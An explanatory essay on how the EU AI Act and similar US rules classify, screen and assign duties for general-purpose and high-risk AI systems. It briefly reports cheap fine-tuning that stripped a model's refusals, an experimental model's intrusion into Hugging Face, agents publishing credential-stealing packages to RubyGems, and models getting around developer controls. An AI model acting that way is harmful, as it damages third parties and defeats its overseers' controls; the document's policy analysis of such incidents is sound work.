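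Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. This seems wise, given how often the radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted wrong suggestions. If a reviewer's approval were enough to avoid the rules, many firms would add a reviewer and change nothing else.

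A list of uses lets a company check whether its planned product is covered before building it. But the list is only a rough guide to harm. A program that turns a doctor's notes into letters to patients is not in Annex III, and because it only drafts text, it probably isn't a medical device either. It could therefore fall outside the high-risk class, even though a mistake in such a letter can do serious harm.

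### Duties attached to the model

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act gives its provider separate duties. The provider must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on which models these duties cover. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text.

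Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, whose capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first figure, and the Commission can add other models. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

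The rules for models correspond roughly to what McDermid and colleagues call upstream safety, and the rules for high-risk uses to downstream safety.

### From chatbot to hiring tool

Responsibility can pass from one company to another as a system changes. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, gives three ways in which a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else made:

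- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through several such cases for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Two of them combine into the history of a single chatbot:

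| Step | Status under the Act | Who owes what |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a language model | General-purpose model | The developer documents it, and does more if it has systemic risk |
| The developer sells a chatbot built on the model and clearly rules out hiring decisions | Not high-risk | The developer makes sure people know they are dealing with an AI |
| A firm gives the chatbot to all its staff | Not high-risk | The firm takes steps to support its staff's AI literacy |
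| The firm builds a tool on the chatbot that ranks job applicants by their CVs | High-risk, with the firm as provider | The firm meets all the duties for high-risk systems |
| A retailer buys the tool, adds video analysis and uses it for promotions too | Still high-risk, probably with the retailer as provider | The retailer assesses the modified tool, and the firm helps |

The fourth step requires no change to the trained network. The firm only has to send the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a well-written instruction. The firm must then manage the tool's risks, keep technical records, design it for human oversight and show that it is accurate enough. It must also carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, which the provider of a hiring tool can do itself. Because the firm also uses the tool, it has a deployer's duties.

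The retailer's changes in the last step probably count as a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. The retailer now uses the tool to evaluate existing employees as well as applicants, and the video feature adds a kind of input that nobody has assessed.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr describes four:

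- An employer extends a tool assessed for entry-level shop jobs to every job it advertises.
- The employer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different groups of people.
- The employer lowers the score an applicant needs for the shortlist, using the settings the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

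How the law treats a change depends heavily on whether the first assessment anticipated it. The second and fourth changes should always prompt new tests, whatever their legal status, because they alter the trained network. The third change needs no new test of the model, but the employer should check whom the new threshold excludes.

A more common case may be an employee who uses the firm's general chatbot and never builds a tool. Suppose a recruiter asks the chatbot to summarise CVs. The European Commission's *Employment* page treats a system that organises information from CVs into a searchable database as exempt, and one that ranks candidates as high-risk. The recruiter can cross that line by then asking, "which three look best?" Schnurr finds it unclear whether such use changes the intended purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. That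 would be a heavy burden to impose for one careless question. But if recruiters routinely build their shortlists this way, applicants face the same risk as they would from a purpose-built tool, and the firm should have to treat the chatbot like such a tool.

Agents make the line even harder to draw. A manager might tell an agent to deal with a full inbox, and the agent might sort the job applications it finds there by quality, even though nobody deployed it for recruitment. The Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system when together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, but nobody intended such a purpose here. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

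### What the first developer still owes

Once the firm becomes the provider of the hiring tool, the chatbot's developer is no longer that tool's provider, but it must still help the firm. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

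However, a developer does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The developer in the table could therefore refuse to hand over its list of known failures, even though it knows more about them than anyone else. Two other rules partly address this problem. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, and the developer of a general-purpose model must give basic documentation to companies that build on it. A small firm may still find it hard to get a large developer to sign an agreement on terms other than the developer's own.

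The exception has a reasonable aim, since a company that never wanted its chatbot used in recruitment shouldn't have to support every recruiter who tries it. But a developer can qualify for it by adding a sentence to its terms of service, even if it does nothing to stop recruiters from using the chatbot.

### Chatbots sold for every purpose

In May 2026 the European Commission published a draft interpretation that covers any system whose instructions, terms and marketing present it as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". Under the draft, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The system would then qualify as high-risk, in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

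On a strict reading, any general chatbot is high-risk unless its provider rules out the uses in Annex III, while on a more lenient reading it is high-risk only if people could foreseeably put it to one of those uses. The difference hardly matters for today's chatbots, because recruiters can be expected to paste CVs into them. Both readings depart from the advice in Ropes & Gray's *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted*, which predates the draft. The law firm told clients that general AI tools were generally not high-risk when employers used them in connection with hiring and firing decisions, though it added that the position was not always clear-cut.

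The draft also bars a provider from excluding recruitment in its terms of service while its advertisements show recruiters using the product. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* points out that national authorities will probably start from them. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

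If the passage survives, most developers of general chatbots will presumably exclude the listed uses rather than meet the high-risk duties for all eight areas. Responsibility would then fall on the employers, schools and banks that use the chatbots for those purposes anyway. This is defensible because they know the setting, but it would protect applicants only if these organisations realise they have become providers, and many probably won't.

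The EU has stopped relying on intended purpose for one kind of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by calling its product a general image editor. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

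This is close to the test of foreseeable use that Trusilo and Danks propose for moral responsibility. It suits a harm that is easy to describe and that safeguards in the system can often prevent. It would be much harder to apply to unfair hiring, where the output may be an ordinary list of names and the harm depends on who is missing from it.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model might also become the provider of a new model, with its own duties at that level. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act itself does not settle what kind of modification has this effect. The Commission's 2025 guidelines fill the gap with a computing test. The modifier becomes a provider if

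computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

A modifier that passes the threshold takes on duties only for the modification, so it would document its own training data but not the original developer's. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the stricter duties.

If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, someone modifying it would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to become a provider. Davidson and colleagues found that improvements which require further training typically use less than 1% of the original training compute, or less than 3 × 10²³ operations in this case. Typical fine-tuning would need more than 33 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

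Under this test, a clinic that trains a model on its old letters does not have to document a general-purpose model, and a company can apply the test before it starts. But the test measures the computing used to change a model, which is a poor guide to the effect of the change. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. Someone who did the same to a powerful open model would not become the provider of a new model under this test, even though the change could matter more for safety than any other made to it.

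The rules on use may still apply. If the clinic's modified model went into a high-risk medical device, the device's provider would have to assess the finished system, including the effects of the fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model with no high-risk purpose would not face this requirement. A second test based on behaviour, such as whether the model refuses far fewer dangerous requests after fine-tuning, would cover some of these models. It would be less predictable than a computing limit, because safety results after fine-tuning can vary with trivial changes to the training setup.

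### Later dates for high-risk systems

The model rules have applied since August 2025, but most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

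The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, with a first deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest are still in development.

If a system was on the market before the cut-off date, its provider can keep selling new copies without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This grace period avoids a sudden recall of working products, but it also gives providers a reason to keep an old design even where a newer model would make fewer mistakes. It also depends on whether the design changes, not on whether the system is used in a new setting.

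### Approving changes in advance

A law that demands a new assessment after every change discourages improvements, while a law that ignores changes lets an old approval cover a different product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a way round this for AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs the agency's permission again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the agency's guidance, a plan has three parts:

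1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm could plan to retune it on each hospital's patients, and promise to release an update only if the updated alarm still catches at least 60% of cases with no more false alarms than before. Such permission could be valuable, since every hospital in the 2026 study had tuned Epic's second sepsis model.

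Similarly, under the AI Act, a change foreseen in the original assessment is not a substantial modification. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but saves the provider and its customers work later. A provider could, however, write a plan so vague that it covers almost anything. The FDA limits this risk by reviewing the test protocol as well as the list of changes. In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool usually does its own assessment, so no outsider would have to approve its plan beforehand.

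Even a good plan can leave out a change's effects on other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's maker improves its accuracy for elderly patients under an approved plan. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm may miss patients it would have caught before, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A plan should therefore require the maker to warn everyone whose systems use its scores, and give them time to test.

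Advance approval works best for changes that the maker can list. It helps little with a general-purpose chatbot, whose riskiest changes are often new uses that its developer did not plan and may never hear about. The firm with the email assistant is better placed because it knows which permission it wants to add next. Its staged trial, with payment limits and triggers fixed in advance, is in effect a change control plan.

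### The case against rules for models

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI is a poor target for regulation. Programs that screen tenants, score borrowers or rank applicants all help someone make a decision about a person, so it makes sense to apply the same rules on discrimination and explanation to all of them. A general-purpose model can do the same work, but it can also write children's stories, which raise concerns about unsuitable material, or computer code, which raises concerns about security. These uses share only technical properties such as the model's size, which reveal little about any particular harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

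They say some laws confuse the two kinds of AI. A New Mexico bill, for example, would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A bank could list these for a credit score based on income and past debts, but a chatbot's developer has no comparable list for a paragraph of text.

Rules tied to a technique can also push companies towards a substitute that is no safer. EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so some seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky. An AI developer could likewise try to build an equally capable model that falls outside the legal definition.

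They would still regulate models as a last resort, if rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Biological weapons are their main candidate, because penalties after an attack would come too late. They also acknowledge that a few large developers control the models that everyone else depends on. A rule for those developers can reach thousands of products at once, and the amount of computing used to build a model is much easier to verify than the model's effects.

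Their criticism applies most strongly to rules that treat a model's size as a measure of its danger. It applies less to the AI Act's duty to document models, because a firm that builds a hiring tool needs information about the underlying model and can't produce it alone. A duty to test for a few catastrophic abilities before anyone has chosen a use also seems justified, for the same reason that a model can sensibly refuse the most dangerous requests about viruses no matter who is asking.

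The July 2026 incident also supports rules that apply before a system has a specific use. OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, so the model had no customers and no intended purpose on any market. Rules for specific uses such as hiring or medicine could not have applied to it. The AI Act's rules for models might not have applied either, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market.

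## How can low-risk systems be screened without restricting them?

The AI Act probably does not require a firm to tell any regulator when it lets its email assistant start paying suppliers. Lawmakers could respond by applying the high-risk rules to every general assistant, or by asking firms only for information. *Screening* means collecting enough information about a system to decide whether it needs closer examination, for example by requiring firms to report that an assistant can now make payments. *Controls* are binding limits or safety requirements on building or using a system, such as a legal cap on those payments.

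### The argument for screening

The case for screening low-risk systems has four steps, and some are easier to dispute than others:

| Step | Is it contestable? |
|---|---|
| An omni-use system's risk class can change after someone has assigned it | Hardly: a firm can turn a general chatbot into a hiring tool with a few instructions |
| A regulator that ignores everything classed as low-risk will not see the change | Partly: complaints, lawsuits and journalists may reveal it, though often after harm has occurred |
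| Full controls on every such system would cost too much | Partly: this depends on the controls and on how much harm they would prevent |
| The regulator should therefore collect information on all of them and restrict only those that a closer look finds risky | Yes: the information has to be cheap and revealing, and the regulator needs staff to act on it |

Regulators sometimes learn about problems without screening. Consumer advocates could expose the Kumma teddy bear's unsafe answers because anyone could buy the bear. Outsiders are less likely to notice problems with a system that writes a clinic's letters, because only clinics can buy it.

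A law can put one light requirement on many systems. The AI Act, for example, requires chatbot developers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. The claim about cost omits this option because it is based on a choice between full controls and none.

The conclusion is the weakest step because it holds only if a change in risk shows up in the information. If a form requires only a product's name and general purpose, the firm could fill it in the same way before and after giving the assistant access to its bank account. A better form would have the firm state what the assistant can do without anyone's approval.

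### Five ways to collect the information

| Design | What the regulator gets | Who provides it | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment and registration | The system's purpose and the ground for treating it as low-risk | The provider | Before sale or first use | An authority can ask for the full assessment and reclassify the system |
| Notice of a new use | The planned use and the exposure it would cause | The company planning it | Before the use begins | The regulator reviews the plan and may restrict it |
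| Incident reports | An account of what went wrong | The developer or deployer | After a failure or near miss | The regulator can investigate and warn others |
| Sampling and testing | Test results | A public body's own testers | At any time | Testers examine the worst results more closely |
| Hardware verification | Evidence of what AI chips have computed | Equipment built into the chips | During or after the computation | Governments decide how to respond to a violation |

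Two of these designs already exist in law. The EU has adopted self-assessment with registration for some AI systems, and the United States requires notice before certain new uses of chemicals.

### The EU's exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider treat a system as low-risk even though its purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's draft guidelines explain where each one stops:

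| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
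| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. *Profiling* means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Under the draft, a program that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply sorting people by age or height doesn't necessarily count as profiling.

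These conditions describe tasks, not levels of risk. According to the draft, a system that meets one of them needs no separate assessment of how much harm it could do, even though some risk may remain. This makes the exemption easy to apply but poorly suited to omni-use systems. A language model that files visa documents could, with one more line of instructions and no change to the model, label them "useful". The draft also removes the exemption from a component if the larger system influences decisions about individuals, so a provider's claim to the exemption may depend on what other companies later connect to its product.

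Before selling or using an exempt system, the provider must write down its assessment. The draft guidelines would have it describe:

1. the system's intended purpose;
2. why the system would normally be high-risk;
3. which condition applies, and why;
4. why the system does not profile people.

Article 6, as published by the European Commission, lets national authorities ask for this assessment and requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. The law firms Cooley and Lewis Silkin report that providers will still have to register but can give less information. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

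Under the shorter form in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, providers must still give their details, the system's name and intended purpose, the condition it relies on for exemption, and whether it is on the market. They no longer have to list the countries where they offer it or summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption. Someone reading an entry could learn that a recruitment tool performs a "narrow procedural task" without learning what makes the task narrow. Since providers must write out their reasons anyway, dropping the summary saves them little work and deprives the public of the most informative part of the entry.

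Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even these entries, according to *Article 49, EU AI Act*, omit the condition on which the provider relies.

If an authority has good reason to think that an exempt system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, the authority orders the provider to bring a misclassified system into line with the high-risk rules. The provider faces fines if it fails to do so in time or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The authority may use the database to choose which systems to check. Its findings could also lead to changes in the exemption itself, because the Commission can add conditions, and must delete one if concrete evidence shows that this is necessary to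 maintain the level of protection.

None of this has been tried yet. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026) carries a report that the register will open only in the second half of 2027. The Omnibus postponed Article 6 for listed uses until December 2027 but did not change the separate article on registration, so it is unclear whether providers must register before then.

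The register will also cover far fewer systems than the argument for screening does. It will list systems that would be high-risk without the exemption. The email assistant, the shop's chatbot and the program that writes a clinic's letters are not on the list of high-risk uses, so their providers will have nothing to register. These systems could become risky later without ever appearing in the register.

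### Notice before a new use of a chemical

US chemical law deals with a similar problem. A solvent may be safe inside a sealed machine but dangerous in a household spray, and its maker may find new customers years after the first safety review. The Toxic Substances Control Act therefore lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue a *significant new use rule*, which names a chemical and the uses that require advance notice. In deciding whether a use is significant, the agency must consider all relevant factors, including:

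- how much of the chemical companies are likely to make and process;
- how far the use changes the type or form of exposure;
- how far it increases the amount and duration of exposure;
- how companies are likely to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical.

These factors mostly concern exposure, because the chemical's toxicity is the same in every use. The same reasoning applies when a firm moves an unchanged model to a new setting.

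A company that wants to make, import or process the chemical for a listed use must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. It describes the use, the expected quantities and the likely exposure of workers and others, and submits the test data it has. The agency then decides whether the use is likely to pose an unreasonable risk. If not, the company can start. If the agency finds such a risk, or lacks the information to judge, it must impose restrictions, which may include a ban.

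Many of these rules follow the first review of a new chemical. The EPA may issue an order that lets a company make a substance on condition that, for example, it releases none into rivers. The order binds only that company, but a new use rule can then treat any release into rivers as a new use, so every other company has to notify the agency before releasing any. The EPA thus decides what will trigger a re-assessment soon after the first review.

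The rules also apply to suppliers, which generally have to either make sure that their customers know about the rule or file a notice themselves. If a supplier learns that a customer is already using the chemical in a listed way without having filed a notice, it generally has to stop supplying that customer unless it alerts the agency and gets written assurance that the customer will comply. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for a chatbot developer that learns some of its customers are recruiters.

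An AI regulator could copy this approach by listing uses and permissions that require notice, such as ranking job applicants or sending payments without approval. But a new use of a chemical involves shipments and often a new production line, whereas an employee can put a chatbot to a new use by typing one sentence, so requiring notice of every new kind of question would be impractical. The regulator would have to limit the requirement to steps that organisations take deliberately, such as connecting a chatbot to patient records or selling it for a new purpose. A recruiter could still casually ask the firm's chatbot which three CVs look best without triggering the requirement.

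The supply chain duties would be hard to apply to open-weight models because the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded the model, whereas a chemical supplier knows where it ships its products.

### Wellness devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, lets makers of low-risk wellness products judge for themselves whether a product qualifies under its guidance *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*. They don't have to register the product or tell the agency. If a product qualifies, the FDA does not intend to examine whether it is legally a medical device or, if it is, whether it meets the rules for devices. To qualify, a product must be intended only for general wellness, such as better sleep or fitness, and must pose little risk to safety, which excludes products such as implants.

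This policy spares the FDA from examining a huge number of step counters and relaxation apps, so it can concentrate on products such as pacemakers. It also leaves the agency without a list of these products or a routine way to notice when one changes.

The boundary can be hard to draw even for simple products. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, that its feature for estimating blood pressure was a medical device. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance to accept some wearables that estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes.

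Whoop had advertised its feature, but a sleep coach built on a language model could start giving advice about chest pain as soon as a user asked, without any announcement. The EU's register would not list the sleep coach, since helping people sleep is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Incident reports

Registration and advance notice work only if someone knows about a new use before it begins. Incident reports can reveal uses that nobody planned, though only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong.

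The AI Act requires incident reports from providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk. A clinic would have no duty under the Act to report a dangerous error in an AI-written letter if the system that wrote it was not high-risk. If the underlying model was very capable, its developer might have to report the error, but only if the developer heard about it and the harm was serious enough.

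The reporting duty has gaps even for the most capable models. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would leave out many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding.

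OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office. The Institute thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident, is a more natural ground for that report than the experimental model that did most of the damage. Earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident, and the Institute suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason.

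California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a higher threshold for reporting incidents. According to the Institute, three of its four categories of reportable incident cover only events that have already caused physical harm. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it caused death or injury. The Institute recommends that developers report near misses and specified observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no harm follows.

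That advice would suit low-risk systems even better, because they cause serious harm less often, so a regulator that waited for it would learn very little. For the email assistant, a reportable event could be any attempt to pay an account that is not on the approved list, including attempts that the payment server blocked. People may still hesitate to report their own mistakes. The Institute suggests borrowing from aviation, where rules protect people from sanctions when they report an incident.

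### Testing by a public body

A public body can also look for problems itself. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark propose that governments invest in measuring the capabilities and effects of AI systems. They argue that traditional governance struggles to keep pace with AI, and that permanent monitoring would help governments identify harmful systems quickly.

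A public body could screen low-risk systems without restricting them by buying access to a sample of products, as an ordinary customer would, and testing them in settings that their providers did not describe. For example, it could ask a sleep-coaching app about chest pain or give a meeting summariser a clinical letter. These tests would not depend on the provider's honesty or foresight. But testers could examine only the version on sale, so they would miss the tools and permissions that a particular firm had added to its own version.

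How large the sample should be depends on what the testers hope to find. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips, suggest that inspectors could thoroughly test a random one in a thousand finished chips for tampering. If inspectors sample a share *p* of all chips and *n* chips are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.001, this is 63% for a batch of 1,000 compromised chips but only 0.1% for a single one. Testing one in a thousand AI deployments would likewise be a reasonable way to find a fault that thousands of them share, but a very poor way to find a dangerous permission at one clinic.

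### Evidence from the chips

Aarne and Petrie focus mainly on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, a proposed technology that would add a special processor to AI chips. This processor could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do. In a *verification-based* agreement, countries would use the chips only to check whether everyone was following agreed standards. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips would enforce the rules themselves, so only the verification-based kind would screen systems without controlling them.

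Rival governments would both have to trust the processor. If they could not agree on one design, each side could make its own version to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors at the factories and a registry of relevant chips and data centres. All this may be worthwhile for the most powerful models, but it would be excessive for monitoring a firm's email assistant.

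The evidence from chips would also be of limited use for noticing when a system moves to a new setting. It could help establish how much computing a company used to train or modify a model, which matters for the AI Act's thresholds. But summarising meeting notes and summarising clinical letters involve much the same computation, so the chip's record might not distinguish them. Aarne and Petrie also expect that an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, which can run many small open models.

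### When a duty to inform becomes a control

A practical test for whether a rule screens companies or controls them is whether a company can go ahead once it has sent the information, even if the regulator disagrees. Article 6(3) counts as screening by this test, because a provider may start selling an exempt system as soon as it has documented and registered it, and an authority that disagrees has to intervene afterwards.

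Even this exemption restricts what a provider can build, because the system has to keep meeting the condition that exempts it. The maker of the visa filing tool can't add a "useful" label without taking on the high-risk duties. Registration takes little work for such a provider, but it may lose customers because of the limit on its product.

The US rule on chemicals fails the test because a company has to wait for the EPA's decision. Until 2016, it could start once the review period ended, unless the agency acted to stop it. Congress then required the agency to reach a finding on every notice, which made the notice much closer to an application for permission. Reviews often take longer than 90 days. The EPA used the word "restrictions" in the title of its 2019 new use rule for asbestos, which covered discontinued products such as vinyl floor tiles.

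Incident reporting doesn't delay anyone in advance, but the duties attached to it can grow. A proposal from the Institute for Law & AI would let California order a developer to investigate specified questions and preserve evidence for five years. These are still duties to provide information, but they could occupy a team of engineers for months. Testing by a public body becomes a restriction if a product must pass before it can be sold. Chips that can prove what they have computed may need only a change of rules to block computations as well.

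The old version of the chemical rule could be a useful model for AI systems whose risk has grown but is still moderate. For example, a firm would tell the regulator that its email assistant was about to start paying suppliers, and could go ahead after, say, two weeks unless the regulator objected. The wait would be a light control, and the firm could use the time to test the limits on its payment server.

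## How much would such screening miss, and is it worth the cost?

Under a two-week notice rule, a regulator would rely on the firm to report that the email assistant can now make payments. The number of risky systems that screening misses therefore depends on when the regulator collects information and which firms send it, as well as on how good the questions are.

### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 systems count as low-risk, and 100 of them will be risky within a year. Each provider fills in a form when its system enters the market. The answers lead the regulator to flag 80% of the risky systems and, wrongly, 5% of the others. If all 100 are already risky at that point, the number of flags is

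0.80 × 100 + 0.05 × 9,900 = 80 + 495 = 575

Only 80 of the flags, or 14%, are right, because harmless systems are so much more common. The regulator misses 20 risky systems.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 become risky only after entry, when somebody gives them a new use or permission. The form can catch only the other 40. It catches 80% of those, or 32, so the regulator misses 68. The form may also flag about three of the 60 by accident, but a closer look would find nothing wrong with them yet.

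If half of those 60 providers report the change, and the regulator examines every report carefully enough to spot the risk, it catches 30 more systems and misses 38.

| Design | Risky systems caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Form at entry | 32 | 68 |
| Better form, which flags 95% of risky systems | 38 | 62 |
| Original form, plus reports from half of the providers whose systems change | 62 | 38 |
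| Original form, plus reports from a tenth of them | 38 | 62 |

Even a perfect form would miss the 60 systems that change later. Reports of changes help much more than the better form does, but they lose that advantage if only one provider in ten sends them.

Low reporting is a danger, which is another reason to limit the duty to steps that organisations take deliberately. The regulator could also repeat the form every year, but if changes happen evenly through the year, it would learn of them six months late on average.

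### What it would cost

Suppose each form or report costs $200 to write and process, and each close examination costs $10,000. The form at entry now produces 530 flags (32 right and 498 wrong), so the total cost is $7.3 million, or about $228,000 for each risky system found.

Firms whose new use is harmless would also report changes. If the regulator receives 500 reports and only 30 concern risky systems, examining them all costs $5.1 million, or $170,000 for each risky system. That is cheaper than the form, even though 94% of the reports concern harmless uses.

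Full controls on all 10,000 systems, at $50,000 each, would cost $500 million. If they made all 100 risky systems safe, that would be 38 more than the form and reports catch together, at an extra cost of about $13 million each. On these figures, screening is worthwhile if catching a risky system prevents more than about $200,000 of harm on average, and full controls are worth the extra cost only if each system that screening misses would do more than about $13 million of harm.

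In the earlier invented comparison, the hospital could expect $750,000 of harm a month, so catching it would cover the cost within two weeks. The office that summarised meeting notes could expect only $200 of harm a month, so examining it would not be worth $10,000. The calculation also assumes that the regulator acts on what it finds and, like any average, it is a poor guide to rare catastrophes.

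### Computing thresholds as a first filter

Lawmakers have chosen a much cheaper filter for the most capable models, the amount of computing used in training. A developer can estimate this before training starts, and few models are large enough to qualify. By April 2025, an estimated 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ operations and only two had passed 10²⁶.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as did the revoked Executive Order 14110. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but would not count as a frontier model in California.

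Many of the best models may fall into that gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. The post calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

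IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, even though it expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

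Lowering the threshold helps only for a time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years.

A developer can also keep the training run small and use more computing power when the model answers questions. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the old US one accounts for this. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. Ansari seems right to conclude that thresholds help identify models that may be highly capable but can't govern what happens after training.

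It is also hard for outsiders to check how much computing power was used to train a model. Developers usually keep the figure secret from competitors, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated it for Claude. A regulator would need a legal right to see the records.

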